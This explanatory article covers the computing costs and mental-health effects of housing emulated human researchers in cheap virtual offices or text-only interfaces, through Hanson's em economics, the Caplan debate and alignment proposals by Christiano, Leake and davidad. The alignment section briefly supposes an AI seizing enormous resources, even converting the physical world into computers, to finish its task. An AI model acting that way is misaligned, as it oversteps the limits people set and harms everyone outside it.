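# Running emulated researchers in cheap virtual offices or through text alone: computing cost and mental health

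## What an emulated researcher is and what its interface supplies

Brain emulation, or uploading, is a proposed technology for running a particular person's mind on a computer. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the basic method, which is to scan a brain in fine detail, build a software model from the scan, and run the model on powerful enough hardware. A faithful enough model would think, remember and work much as that person does. The economist Robin Hanson calls such a model an "em". No human emulation exists. The most complete working brain models today are of worms and flies, and even those fall well short of the definition.

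That definition requires more than matching behaviour. Suppose a system with state x and inputs I updates by the rule x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and produces outputs O(t) = g(x(t)). A second system simulates the first if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if its update rule is also f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states. Brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no model will track one exactly, and Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a looser standard in which the model's errors stay smaller than the brain's own noise. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on someone's diary. It can pick up the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make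 one up. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

An emulated researcher needs most of the original person's memories and skills, and it must be able to do a whole human job. It must also keep learning. Sandberg and Bostrom write that a model whose synapses (the connections between neurons) never changed would be "a severely confused mind, trapped in anterograde amnesia", unable to form new long-term memories. Because an emulated researcher can change, the conditions it runs in can have lasting effects on it.

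Emulated researchers are attractive mostly because software is easy to copy. Raising and training a scientist takes decades, while copying an emulated one takes a file transfer and more hardware. The operator, meaning whoever pays for that hardware and sets the conditions, could assign a thousand copies to different problems, save each one's state, reset a copy to an earlier state, or end it after an afternoon's work. Sandberg and Bostrom thought the economic effects could be immense. Hanson has written a detailed economic forecast based on the idea, and some people who work on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what their designers intend) have proposed giving their hardest problems to emulated researchers in sealed settings.

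An emulation's speed is also adjustable, within limits. If computing power is scarce, early emulations will probably run slower than living brains. The speed of light limits how fast an emulation can run when several computers share it. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross a living brain, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so computers sharing one emulation at normal speed have to be within 300 kilometres of each other. At a thousand times normal speed, they have to be within 300 metres. At that speed, a reply that takes someone outside one minute to write would also arrive nearly seventeen subjective hours later for the emulation, so it would spend most of its life with whatever the operator had chosen to simulate.

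### The loop between brain, body and surroundings

A brain model on its own sends out motor signals but has no body to move. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore describe a running system that also includes a body simulation and an environment simulation. The body simulation turns motor signals into movement, tracks the body's internal state and sends sensation back to the brain model. The environment simulation supplies the surroundings that the body sees, hears and touches. Supervising software allocates computing power, makes backups and handles security.

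When an emulated researcher answers a question from someone outside, the environment simulation shows the message on a virtual screen and calculates the light reaching the simulated eyes. The body simulation converts that light into the signals an optic nerve would carry. The brain model updates its neurons, perhaps ten thousand times for each second of experience, and during these updates the researcher reads, thinks and starts to type. Motor signals move the simulated fingers, and the environment simulation registers the keystrokes. It then shows the letters on the screen, sends back the feel and sound of the keys, and passes the text to the outside world. All of this happens continuously, and each movement changes the sensory input that follows.

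The body also maintains the brain's chemical environment by supplying glucose, hormones and dissolved gases, and Sandberg and Bostrom expect that an emulation will need at least some of this. The spinal cord holds learned motor skills. If an operator scanned only the brain and attached a generic cord, the emulation might be nearly paralysed for subjective months while it relearned how to move. Scanning the original cord as well would add a negligible computing load, since it has about a ten-thousandth as many neurons as the brain.

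A crude version of this loop already runs for a fruit fly. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a model of about 140,000 neurons that exchanges signals with a simulated 87-joint body every 15 milliseconds, an interval the company concedes may be too slow for some behaviours. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, by Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), tests how much the signals returning from the body matter. Its simulated fly reached 95% of the odour sources placed behind obstacles, but only 2% when the same leg commands were replayed with the senses switched off. Muñoz Arias (2026), in *The cyborg fly*, rebuilt this system and traced the steering to a hand-written rule that took a single number from the neural network. That weakens the claim that the fly's wiring does the navigating, but not the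 finding that steering fails without sensation, which holds whichever part of the loop does the steering.

### Adequate and convincing simulations

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish adequate from convincing simulations of both the body and the environment. An adequate body simulation gives the emulation enough of the right kind of information to function and act, while a convincing one feels nearly or exactly like the original body. An adequate environment supplies enough input to activate the emulation and let it interact, so that observers can evaluate its state and function. A convincing environment is hard or impossible for the person inside to tell from physical reality.

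By this definition, an environment is adequate if engineers can use it to check that an emulation works, whether or not anyone could live there for years. Sandberg and Bostrom thought that 2008 game engines and the online world Second Life were probably adequate already, though these covered only sight and sound. They suggested that convincing environments might be necessary only where the long-term mental well-being of emulated humans or other mammals was at stake. They thought a person might adapt to a merely adequate world but would probably find it confining or lacking in stimulation. They did not test this judgement.

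A scene is convincing if it seems plausible to the person in it, even if it is not physically accurate. People who are not paying direct attention fail to notice when an object's length changes by 20%, and even attentive viewers miss changes of about 3%. A designer can exploit these tolerances. Body and environment can also differ in quality. An operator might give an emulation a convincing body in a bare room, or a body that feels numb in a photorealistic building.

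### A ladder of interfaces

An operator might choose one of several arrangements between full realism and bare text. Each leaves out some input that the next more realistic one supplies to the mind.

The top level is a convincing world in which all the senses work, including sight, hearing, touch, smell, taste, temperature, balance and proprioception (the sense of where one's limbs are). Touch is demanding because it may need about a thousand updates a second to feel realistic, compared with about thirty for vision. The emulation can go outdoors, eat a meal and sit in a room with other people.

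The next level down is the game-quality office, where light and surfaces look like those of a video game. The emulation can still walk about, look out of a window and meet colleagues who have faces and voices, but it can't smell, taste, or feel texture or warmth. Its body moves adequately, though the movement doesn't feel quite right.

The next level down is a fixed room with a screen, where the researcher sits at a desk and everything new appears on the display. The researcher hardly walks, so it loses most of the changing views and shifts of balance that come with walking. Other people appear only as pictures or messages. The researcher can still direct its eyes and see and feel its hands, so its own movements still change what it perceives.

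The fourth rung has no virtual room. In a living brain, signals from the retina first pass through early visual areas, which pick out features such as edges and motion. They then reach higher areas that respond to whole objects or written words. An operator could skip the pixels and write activity directly into those higher areas. The emulation would then get the result of seeing something, but with no detailed scene behind it, and moving its eyes would reveal nothing more unless the operator built that response by hand.

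This requires knowledge that emulation otherwise does without, so it may not be the saving it appears to be. A central hope of the scan-and-run approach is that engineers can copy a brain's parts and local rules without understanding the whole. Sandberg and Bostrom call it relatively trivial to add sights and sounds to the body model, whereas signals that go directly into the brain have to "make sense as neural signals". Someone would have to know which pattern of neural activity represents a given diagram for a given person. Eon Systems does something distantly similar with its fly. It uses a separate model of the visual system to predict how visual neurons would respond, then feeds those predictions into the main brain model. The company describes the result as somewhat "decorative", because these signals do not yet substantially affect what the fly does.

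The most minimal interface is text alone, and the emulation perceives nothing else. It has no hands to type with, so the operator must read its replies from the brain model's activity. It also loses proprioception, which came from the body simulation. The brain model's sensory inputs still need some value at every moment, and a constant zero from the limbs may feel more like numbness or paralysis than like having no body. Nobody has run such a mind, so this is an inference from how the system works. The emulation would probably still need some simulated body chemistry.

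### Two meanings of "text-only"

People sometimes say that emulated researchers would work "through text alone", which can mean two very different things. With text-only contact, the emulation exchanges only text with people outside its computer, but it may still have a simulated body, a garden and a dozen friends. With text-only experience, text is all the emulation perceives.

An operator might restrict an emulation's contact with the outside world to text for security, because text is easy to log and inspect, while still giving the emulation a convincing world to live in. Restricting its whole experience to text would instead be a way to save computing or engineering effort. A person at a remote station who writes home by email is a fair but imperfect comparison for text-only contact. The nearest human comparisons for text-only experience are sensory deprivation and severe paralysis, so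 evidence that people cope well with text-only contact is a poor guide to the effects of text-only experience.

An emulated researcher at a virtual desk by a window and one aware of nothing but the memo it is writing could produce transcripts that look identical. An outside reader of a well-argued memo can't tell directly which kind of researcher wrote it.

### Where emulation research stands

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They surveyed five species. In the roundworm *C. elegans*, models that combine the nervous system, body and surroundings reproduce basic behaviours. Models of the whole fruit fly brain predict how particular circuits drive feeding and grooming, while much of the work on zebrafish larvae covers individual circuits. Mouse and human work remained at the proof-of-concept stage. The largest piece of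 human brain mapped down to its synapses was about a cubic millimetre, less than a millionth of the whole, and only 104 of its roughly 16,000 cells had been fully checked. Researchers have run simulations that approach the human brain in size, but these use simplified neurons and aren't based on a real person's wiring, which no one has mapped.

Mapping even a mouse brain is expensive. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust report that estimated $200–300 million for imaging the brain's wiring and a further $7–21 billion for people to check the tracing. Better AI tracing has since cut the checking cost sharply, to about the cost of imaging according to Zanichelli and colleagues. The Allen Institute, one of whose scientists contributed to their survey, thinks a human emulation is probably a few decades away.

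The term "digital twin" can also refer to a model of brain activity that does not recreate any person's mind. Stanford University announced a project to build one in November 2026. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports that the team will train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Such scans cannot resolve individual neurons.

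Among animals with legs, the work on flies is the furthest along. In September 2026 researchers published a complete wiring map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls the largest brain map to date. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) explains that such a map counts the synapses between two neurons but omits their exact strength and delay and the neurons' electrical properties. Muñoz Arias ran this map and a female fly's in simulated bodies and found that the wiring alone produced specific reflexes. Sugar made the mouthparts extend, and a leg resisted when pushed. But neither fly could hold itself upright, walk on six coordinated legs or fly stably without engineered controllers.

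Those controllers make demonstrations hard to interpret. When Eon Systems showed its fly walking and grooming in March 2026, posts by people at the company led many viewers to believe that an insect had been uploaded. The Carboncopies Foundation objected in *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* that the body software already contained the walking and grooming routines, and the brain model only switched them on. Eon Systems itself says its model largely lacks learning, hormonal changes and internal states such as hunger. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) made the point more starkly by connecting a worm's wiring to a fly's body and training an artificial network to translate between them. The hybrid walked like a real fly but revealed nothing about either animal.

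If the wrong brain can produce lifelike walking, then competent prose from an emulated researcher would be weak evidence that its mind was intact. This is also an inference, from flies to a technology nobody has built. It matters most for researchers who work through text alone, because an operator who looked only at the output would have no other evidence.

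## The case for cheap virtual offices

The best-known case for running emulated people in inexpensive surroundings comes from economics. *The Age of Em* (Hanson, 2016) uses standard physics, economics and psychology to describe a society in which emulations do most of the work. Hanson assumes competitive markets and light regulation, partly because economists can predict most reliably under those conditions. He told Gizmodo that most emulations would do desk jobs such as engineering or finance in virtual offices. Research would fit the same pattern. In an earlier talk, *Extraordinary Society of Emulated Minds*, Hanson (2012) estimated that office work would make up about 80% of the total, with the rest done by emulations in various physical bodies.

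Hanson thinks these workers would be poor, earning barely enough to cover the cost of running them. He also thinks their offices would be pleasant, because a pleasant office would cost very little compared with the brain that uses it. He acknowledges that this is uncertain. If his main assumptions hold, he expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of the situations that arise.

### Wages close to the cost of hardware

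A company that wants a thousand good programmers today has to find a thousand people, and their scarcity keeps their pay high. With emulation, Google could find one excellent programmer and copy her a thousand times, an example the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) gives in *Book Review: Age of Em*. An emulation that asked for much more than its running costs would then lose the job to a copy that asked for less. Hanson expects this competition to push almost all wages down to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities, once emulations of about a thousand people are competing for jobs and about a thousand useful adjustments to their minds are available.

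An emulation needs computers, energy, cooling, buildings and communication lines to exist. Hanson estimates that it would spend about as much on energy and cooling as on renting its hardware. To pay for all this, it would work half or more of its waking hours, perhaps twelve hours per subjective day.

Bryan Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, asked on Econlib (2009) why emulations would be poor if working virtual reality could let everyone preside over a simulated utopia. He doubted that anyone would care whether the simulation was accurate down to the microscopic level. One reader answered that computing power is finite, so its owners must eventually choose between running more minds and giving existing minds better surroundings. The economist Tyler Cowen suggested that Hanson would expect virtual people to be the easiest thing to produce. On this view, emulations would stay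 poor even if their scenery took little computing power, because competition would lead owners to use the power saved to run more emulations.

The same choice arises even if nobody pays the emulations a wage. A laboratory with a fixed computing budget might have to choose between running fifty researchers in a better virtual building and fifty-one in a plainer one.

Hanson also assumes that other kinds of AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive, so demand for emulated labour will last a long time. AI has advanced much faster since 2016 than he assumed. AI systems need no virtual office, so emulations competing with them would face more pressure to cut costs than Hanson supposed, and there might be few jobs for emulations at any price.

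### What a workable world costs

Hanson accepts that, for many familiar places, a simulation that an emulation couldn't tell from the physical place even after careful examination might take many times as much computing as emulating the brain. This is roughly what Sandberg and Bostrom call a convincing environment. Hanson's argument that virtual surroundings need little computing is about something closer to what they call an adequate one.

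His main evidence is that people today are routinely comfortable, and moderately productive, in video game worlds, which need far less computing power than a human-speed emulation would. He infers that worlds that take little computing power could support the vast majority of what emulations do, at work and at leisure.

Everyday experience with video games shows that people can do skilled things through crude graphics, but it is much weaker evidence about living for years in a world of the same quality. A video game usually supplies only sight and sound, and the player can stop at any time. The physical world supplies the player's chair, the warmth of the room, the weight of the player's limbs and the next meal. An emulation would get these from the simulation or go without them.

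Hanson also thinks it may become possible to reduce the computing needed for the simulation even further by skipping the individual points of an image and sending lines and areas directly to the neurons that represent them. This would be less drastic than writing whole objects or words into the higher visual areas, because it bypasses only the first stages of vision.

Even this step requires knowing how a particular brain represents a line. That fits awkwardly with Hanson's assumption that engineers will understand brains too poorly to do more than copy emulations and make limited changes to them. But he offers the idea as a possibility, and the rest of his cost argument works without it.

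Running emulations faster wouldn't much change the virtual office's share of the total cost. Hanson expects the cost of an emulation to rise in proportion to its speed, over a range from about a million times slower than a human to a million times faster. A researcher at a thousand times human speed would need a thousand times as many images per second of clock time, but emulating the brain would also cost a thousand times as much.

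Within these limits, employers would pay for more realism only where it made workers more productive. Emulations might prefer worlds that cost more to run than their own brains, but few could afford them. The office also could not be too distracting, so a plain room may be better than a spectacular one during working hours. Some improvements would cost almost nothing, such as letting each person in a shared office see it in their own choice of colours, add useful labels to objects, or look through a wall. Hanson warns, however, that too many overlays can interfere with perception.

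A researcher could have a beautiful virtual building cheaply, but filling it with people who did no useful work would multiply the cost. Hanson says intelligent simulated characters would usually cost too much, presumably because holding a real conversation takes something like a whole mind. An emulation's friends and colleagues would therefore mostly be other working emulations, and he expects whole teams to work, socialise and retire together.

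### Mansions and huts

In the summary in the book's first chapter, Hanson predicts that emulations will live in virtual worlds of "spectacular" quality, without intense hunger, cold, grime, illness or pain. From outside, an emulation city would be a hot, dense mass of computer racks and cooling pipes, but its inhabitants might see sunlit spires above broad green boulevards. He also expects their world to look more "cartoonish" than the physical one, so it could be spectacular without being photorealistic.

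A physical mansion costs more than a hut because it takes more land, materials and labour. The computing power needed to simulate a building depends on how much detail the software has to work out at each moment, and a dirty floor can have as much detail as a marble one. Hanson made this point in an online discussion of one of his talks, while he was still writing the book.

One participant doubted that luxurious worlds would be common if wages fell to the cost of making another copy. Existing virtual worlds needed specialised graphics processors, and much of their scenery never changed. Even *Crysis*, a game famous for its graphics, would be very unpleasant to be stuck in. The participant thought Hanson would do better to argue that good surroundings might cost 1% or less of what a mind costs and raise productivity by about 1%. Even then, competition might eventually remove them if that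 1% could be better spent elsewhere.

Hanson replied that a dirty, smelly hut costs as much to simulate as a vast mansion. He added that an employer might spend an extra 0.1% of the brain's computing cost on virtual reality if it raised productivity by more than 0.1%.

A critic answered that detail would become the luxury. Rich emulations would have worlds that felt right, while poor ones would live in palaces that looked, felt, sounded and smelled subtly and unpleasantly wrong. This is a better objection, because the critic accepts that the hut and the mansion cost the same. Hanson agreed that very high detail is expensive in any setting, but he saw no clear reason why the detail available for, say, 0.1% of the cost of running a brain would usually be unpleasant or disturbing.

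The critic then conceded. Greg Egan's novel *Permutation City* (1994) opens with emulated people who keep killing themselves, and the critic explained that this had led them to assume an emulation would need a lifelike world that took a lot of computing. The concession was reasonable, since a novel isn't evidence of how emulations would feel. But it didn't support Hanson's figure. How detailed a virtual office 0.1% allows depends on how much computing the brain itself needs, and neither Hanson nor the critic had measured how people feel after a year in surroundings of that quality.

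Others in the discussion asked about the mansion's size. Even if a mansion has hundreds of rooms, the software only has to simulate in detail the room the emulation is in. Winding passages can keep the next room out of sight, a trick game designers already use. But someone still has to design all the rooms, and a participant pointed out that production costs for big-budget games had reached hundreds of millions of dollars.

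Design costs would matter little in Hanson's economy, which has billions or perhaps trillions of emulations. If a trillion of them shared a virtual city that cost $200 million to design, each one's share would be a fiftieth of a cent. For a project with only a thousand emulated researchers, the same city would cost $200,000 per researcher. Such a project would probably adapt an existing game world instead, and its researchers would have to do without whatever that world lacked.

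### Selecting hardy workers

Hanson's emulations would be highly unusual people. In his 2012 talk, he said that firms would scan the "smartest, most conscientious, most well-adapted workers" they could find. In the book, most emulations descend from about a thousand people, but he told Horgan in *When Simulations Replace Reality* that the number would be a few hundred. He compares the emulations to Olympic medallists, billionaires and heads of state, and expects them to love their jobs. Based on research about productive workers, he also expects them to be gritty, conscientious, agreeable, religious, married, extraverted and low in neuroticism.

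An operator who can choose workers this carefully doesn't need an office that suits the average person. If only one person in ten thousand could work well for years in a plain virtual room, about 800,000 such people would be alive today, far more than Hanson's economy needs.

Selection would help much less with a specialised research project. If 10,000 people have the skills to work on a particular problem, and tolerance for the room is unrelated to skill, the same rate leaves one candidate. Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brains of people at the peak of their careers, so that candidate would also have to accept losing their body and brain. His argument from selection is therefore weaker for the first emulated researchers than for a large, mature economy of emulations.

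The traits that make someone productive may not help them tolerate poor surroundings. Low neuroticism would probably help. Extraversion might make a solitary office harder to live in, although Hanson's teams would provide company. Selection is also limited to the human range. Hanson told Horgan that emulations would keep roughly the ordinary range of human desires, including desires that no longer served a purpose. He thinks operators could weaken some inclinations, such as those for art, sex or parenting, but would be unlikely to remove any large human capacity entirely. If a worker became depressed anyway, the operator might restore a version saved before the problem began.

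### Comfort, pain and altered minds

If a hut costs as much to simulate as a mansion, an operator would choose whichever got more work done. Hanson's expectation of comfort therefore depends on his claim that comfortable people work better. Caplan argued against this claim in a 2016 review on Econlib.

Caplan asked why operators wouldn't motivate emulations with hunger, exhaustion, pain or the threat of death. Hanson argues in his book that employers today almost never use pain, which suggests that it isn't very useful in advanced jobs. Caplan replied that free workers would quit, whereas emulations might have no way to leave. He pointed to Stalin's nuclear scientists, who quickly produced a bomb while fearing execution if they failed.

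Hanson answered that slaves in Stalinist Russia and Nazi Germany were not known for being productive. According to the research on motivation he had read, threats of pain seem to help only with the most routine and physical work. Employers who want people to be creative, think carefully or take initiative mostly rely on other motives. Caplan (2016), in *The Age of Em: Reply to Robin*, objected that this research covers workers who are free to quit. He also argued that the labour camps were mainly meant to crush enemies, so their low output is weak evidence of what coercion can achieve.

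Caplan added that slave-owners often didn't know how much a particular slave could do. If they set a high quota, they ended up punishing people who were already doing their best. An operator with many copies of one worker would know that worker's abilities much better, and could use harsh threats to enforce quotas the worker could meet.

This is a strong argument for routine work, where one copy's output is a good guide to another's. It is weaker for research, because nobody knows in advance how long an unsolved problem should take or whether it has a solution. If a thousand copies all fail, the operator can't easily tell whether they were lazy or the problem was impossible. In *The Future of Slavery*, Hanson lists factors that affect whether coercion is profitable. A related one is that workers usually know more than their masters about the details of the work, and others are the cost of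 monitoring and the risk of sabotage. His book adds that low wages would remove most of the profit from owning slaves, since a free emulation would cost little more to employ. The Soviet case still shows that scientists can do difficult work under threat, although it doesn't show that they would have done worse without it.

Caplan also expected operators to copy the most "robot-like" people they could find, meaning humble workaholics with little personal life. Such workers might not need friends, leisure or an attractive office. Hanson replied in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* that the most productive people he knows are nothing like this. He added that none of the dozens of articles on worker productivity he used in writing the book suggested that robot-like workers or tortured slaves do best in modern jobs. In *Caplan Debate Status*, he traced the dispute to a broader disagreement about competition.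 Caplan thinks competition would produce docile slaves unless strong moral feeling prevented it, while Hanson doubts that docile slaves would be the most productive workers.

Alexander accepts that life on subsistence wages could look luxurious in a virtual world. He is more worried that emulations would have no free time and that employers would alter their minds. An operator might be able to apply a stimulant's effect to selected parts of an emulated brain, without bodily side effects, and restore a saved copy if something went wrong. Employers might also control their workers' reward centres, the brain systems involved in pleasure and motivation. If this worked, an operator could make a researcher content with a bare room and would not need to pay for a better one.

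Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that much of what looks like wasted time is useful. Breaks improve productivity, and this doesn't seem to depend much on how motivated the worker is. A wandering mind can notice hidden problems and opportunities, and workers who build good relationships often do better than those who focus only on the immediate task.

According to Hanson's book, mental performance falls by about 0.1% for each minute of work and recovers by about 1% for each minute of rest. After an hour's work a researcher would be about 6% less effective, and six minutes of rest would make up the loss. Hanson concludes that breaks should take up roughly a tenth of the working day. These figures give an operator a reason to give researchers breaks, but they come from people who rested in the physical world, so they don't show how good a virtual break room would need to be.

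Hanson offers no assurances about the long run, and he accepts that the most competitive minds would not be exactly like present human ones. His reply to Alexander concerns the early period, when engineers can copy minds but can't redesign them. He thinks an operator in that period would do better to keep most of the ordinary human habits that help people work than to remove them.

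## Alignment proposals that put emulated researchers in sealed settings

Hanson's emulations work for competing employers. Some writers on AI alignment instead imagine emulated researchers, alone or in groups, working on questions that people outside have no time to settle, such as what goals a very powerful AI should have. The setting would be sealed so that the AI could not manipulate the people whose judgement would guide it. The researchers would also have far more time to think than anyone outside.

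These proposals are mostly about the mathematics or the brain scanning, and contain much less about the room the researcher would wake up in.

### A person with an unlimited computer

In *A formalization of indirect normativity* (2012), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed that an AI should pursue whatever goals a thoughtful person would finally settle on if they had a computer of unlimited power and as much time as they wanted. Nobody would then have to write the goals down in advance. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this general approach "indirect normativity".

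Christiano turned the idea into a mathematical definition with two parts. One is a description of a particular human brain, which a program would find by searching for a model that explains a set of brain-imaging data. The other is an idealised computer, such as one that runs Python with unlimited memory. The emulated person writes programs, reads the results and produces a single number, which the AI tries to make as high as possible. With unlimited computing power, the person could simulate the AI and its effects on the world, and give a high number only if it had behaved well.

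Christiano offered this as the first precisely specified goal he knew of that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions. He did not think it was an adequate way to control AI.

In Christiano's proposal, the person starts with a computer and a way to type programs into it, but no colleagues or furnished world. In an informal example at the beginning of his post, the person thinks for a hundred years, but in the full version the person decides when to stop.

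One reader took this for a plan to put an army of emulations on supercomputers that did not exist, and compared it to fighting global warming by building a city on the moon. Another pointed out that the AI would only have to reason about what the person would probably conclude, without running the emulation, much as someone can guess what a careful friend would decide after long thought. A third warned that guessing might not be enough in practice, and that the AI might seize enormous resources to work out the answer in full.

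If nobody runs the emulation, putting the imagined person in a bare cell instead of a palace saves no computing. The person's sanity still matters, because the AI will act on whatever it predicts the person would conclude. If the person would have broken down, an accurate prediction will lead the AI to act on the wishes of someone having a breakdown. Whether anyone suffers depends on how the AI makes its prediction. A rough guess probably involves nobody's experience, while a calculation detailed enough to follow the person's thoughts might amount to running the emulation.

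### Ten years in a box

Another reader compared the proposal to kidnapping someone and keeping them in a box for the rest of their life to answer one obvious moral question, such as whether to cure a man of cancer. The prisoner might become resentful, develop a mental illness after the first ten years, and give the wrong answer out of spite. An emulation of the prisoner would feel the same.

The reader thought the obvious remedies would cause their own problems. Engineers couldn't just cut out the parts of the brain responsible for boredom or resentment. Entertainment might distract the person from the question or change their values. If the simulation was going to stop as soon as the answer arrived, the person might think mostly about their approaching death.

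The reader gave no evidence for the ten years, which was a guess. Christiano replied that the comparison was not quite right, because the person in his proposal has unlimited computing power. Early on, that person would probably build an extremely pleasant environment to work in and create a community of emulations of themselves, emulations of other people, or people reconstructed from simulations of worlds like Earth.

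This is a good answer to the worry about a lifetime in a bare box, but it ignores the time needed to build the pleasant environment. At $100,000 per worker per year, a $200 million video game takes 2,000 years of labour. Unlimited computing would shorten that a great deal, but one person working alone might still need a long time. If the computer displayed only text, the person couldn't enter the finished world. They would have to write a program in which a copy of themselves lived there, while the original stayed at the keyboard.

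The reader replied that building a world from scratch could change the builder. Early decisions about the environment would influence later ones, so a small difference at the start might lead to a very different person at the end. The reader compared the possible effect on someone's character to that of an untested psychedelic drug. Temptation was another risk, since someone who started by creating an attractive companion might end up stimulating their own pleasure centres. With no deadline, they could also put off the question indefinitely.

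A community might not help as much as Christiano hoped. Another critic argued that the first person would have to organise a society of emulations that stayed productive and kept its values, while also preserving their own, and that this was far too hard for one person. Someone else objected to reconstructing people from simulated Earths because the search would also create worlds full of suffering, and no moral person would carry it out.

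Christiano himself suggested another way the person's values could shift. Anyone who found themselves with infinitely powerful computers would realise they were in a hypothetical situation, and he said that in their place he would change his views about how much hypothetical people matter. Another reader, reasoning similarly, concluded that the people inside might tell the AI to look after them instead of the humans outside.

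The kidnapping objection is about surroundings that are too poor, and the rejoinder is about too much freedom to improve them. A definition could avoid most of both problems by including a comfortable house, a library and some colleagues from the start, and limiting what the person can change. One participant warned against over-engineering the starting conditions but wanted safeguards that would encourage good research.

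Choosing the questions carefully would also help. In a later discussion, a commenter argued that people should leave the technical problems to the simulation but settle questions of value now, because they agree more with their present selves than with simulated future selves. An outsider can check a proof without knowing its author's state of mind, but a judgement about what humanity ought to want is much harder to check, so its reliability depends more on the researcher having stayed well.

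### The same week, many times over

Tamsin Leake, of the alignment research group Orthogonal, developed a plan that also relies on a hypothetical person, but this person works during an ordinary week of their own past.

Before launching the AI, a user generates a large block of random data, perhaps a gigabyte, and looks at it. The data is noise, so the user does nothing special. The AI's goal refers to what would have happened if the block had contained a message instead, such as a request for an action that would save the world. The user would have recognised the message, worked on it and saved an answer. Leake calls the time from seeing the block to saving the answer a "question-answer counterfactual interval", or QACI, and suggests that it should last about a week.

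A week is not enough time to solve the problem, so the user can answer with a note to a second user in another hypothetical version of the same week. The second user starts with the same memories as the first, plus the note. Each user can also request a calculation of any size in their note, and the next user will receive the result. This continues until one of them declares the work finished and supplies a formula for scoring the AI's possible actions.

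The definition is based on what would have happened if one piece of data in the physical world had been different, so nobody has to design a virtual office. The user keeps their body, home and friends, and can go for a walk. The interval is short mainly for security, because in a longer one somebody might launch a dangerous AI that could forge the answer.

The user does, however, receive the alarming news that they are fictional. Leake explains the plan through a conversation between characters from the anime series *Evangelion*, and one of them asks what happens if the user "goes crazy" on realising this. Another replies that everyone in the conversation is fictional too, and that some people, including, she believes, herself, understand these ideas well enough to act correctly anyway. A third then erases everybody's memory of the exchange.

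The scene is a joke, but it contains Leake's only answer there, which is to choose the right person. That might work, since people do receive terrible news and carry on with their jobs. But nobody has received this particular news with good reason to believe it, so a volunteer's confidence is weak evidence that they would cope. And because every new week begins before the message arrives, every version of the user has to absorb the shock for the first time.

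Leake's main protection against failure is to have many versions of the user work on each step, with later versions ignoring any answer that is missing or garbled. Suppose one week in a hundred goes wrong for a random reason, such as a road accident. With three versions working independently, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if learning that they are hypothetical would leave the user too distressed to work, every version will fail, however many there are.

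As with Christiano's proposal, the AI would only have to estimate what these users would write. But one commenter asked what would happen to the virtual people if the AI simulated them in detail. Leake suggested that the AI could save them or recompute them later, and added that, as the user, Leake would probably accept those "local deaths" for a better chance of saving the world. In a related design by Leake, the AI actually runs a program, which might contain simulated researchers with as much time as they need. The AI would turn the whole physical world into computers to run it, so there would be little need to save computing power on the researchers' virtual surroundings.

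### Running real researchers faster

David Dalrymple, usually known as davidad, proposed scanning real people and running them as emulations. He presented the plan to about thirty researchers in Oxfordshire in May 2023. According to Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), they were interested because many people had come to expect powerful AI sooner, and an emulation might be "human-aligned simply by being based directly on human brains".

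*Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023) is a discussion of davidad's plan to upload alignment researchers, between davidad, Anders Sandberg, Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the organiser, who posts as jacobjacob. Jacobjacob described the plan as a third way of making the future go well, besides slowing AI down or making alignment researchers more productive, in that it would "simply" run the researchers faster. Davidad thought human emulation before 2040 might be possible with unlimited funding.

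Most of the conversation is about scanning. One method expands brain tissue elevenfold in each direction so that ordinary light microscopes can see its fine structure. A human brain of 1,400 cubic centimetres would then fill about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covering 10,000 cubic microns a second would need about 190 trillion seconds, so finishing in ten years would take around 600,000 microscopes, which would cost about $120 billion at $200,000 each. Powerful X-ray sources might reduce the cost of the imaging equipment to $3 billion, but only if the shapes of cells and synapses reveal enough about the proteins in them.

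The participants say almost nothing about what the researchers would perceive, who would keep them company or how long they would run. But the scanning figures suggest that the first operator would have little reason to economise on design. A virtual city costing $200 million would add less than 7% to the cheaper imaging budget and about 0.2% to the more expensive one. These percentages exclude the cost of computing the city for every copy every day.

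The plan also doesn't specify what the output should be, beyond progress on alignment. The organiser compared it with OpenAI's proposal at the time to build an automated alignment scientist, and thought an emulation might offer a better guarantee of good values than a language model. One participant added that people know roughly how human minds work and can recognise signs that something is seriously wrong. At the workshop, the researcher Jacob Cannell argued that emulation would also have to cost no more than equally capable AI.

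AI systems now do a good deal of research themselves, and they don't require a brain scan, so getting faster researchers is a much weaker reason to build emulations than it was in 2023. The argument from trust still holds, but only while the emulation's mind remains recognisably human, which a badly chosen setting could put at risk.

The dialogue ends with a list of questions the participants did not get to, including whether an emulation might resemble the patient H.M., whose brain surgery left him with the kind of amnesia that Sandberg and Bostrom feared for a model with unchanging synapses. A commenter suspected that such an emulation could do tasks it had already mastered but nothing that required minutes of thought. An emulation with milder amnesia might think well for an hour and then lose track of what it was doing. Its operator would have to run it for short periods, whether or not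 that was good for the emulated researcher.

### Copies that last a few hours

Some operators might choose short runs because a researcher who exists for an afternoon has no time to become lonely or bored, as someone might over several years. In the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *Q&A with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that most emulations will be "spurs", copies that last a few hours before they end or retire.

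Hanson presents spurs as a feature of an economy in which copying is easy, and using them to protect mental health is an inference from that. They would protect only against harm that takes longer than a single run to appear. A dull office might do little damage in an afternoon, but a researcher who perceived only text might have trouble within the first hour.

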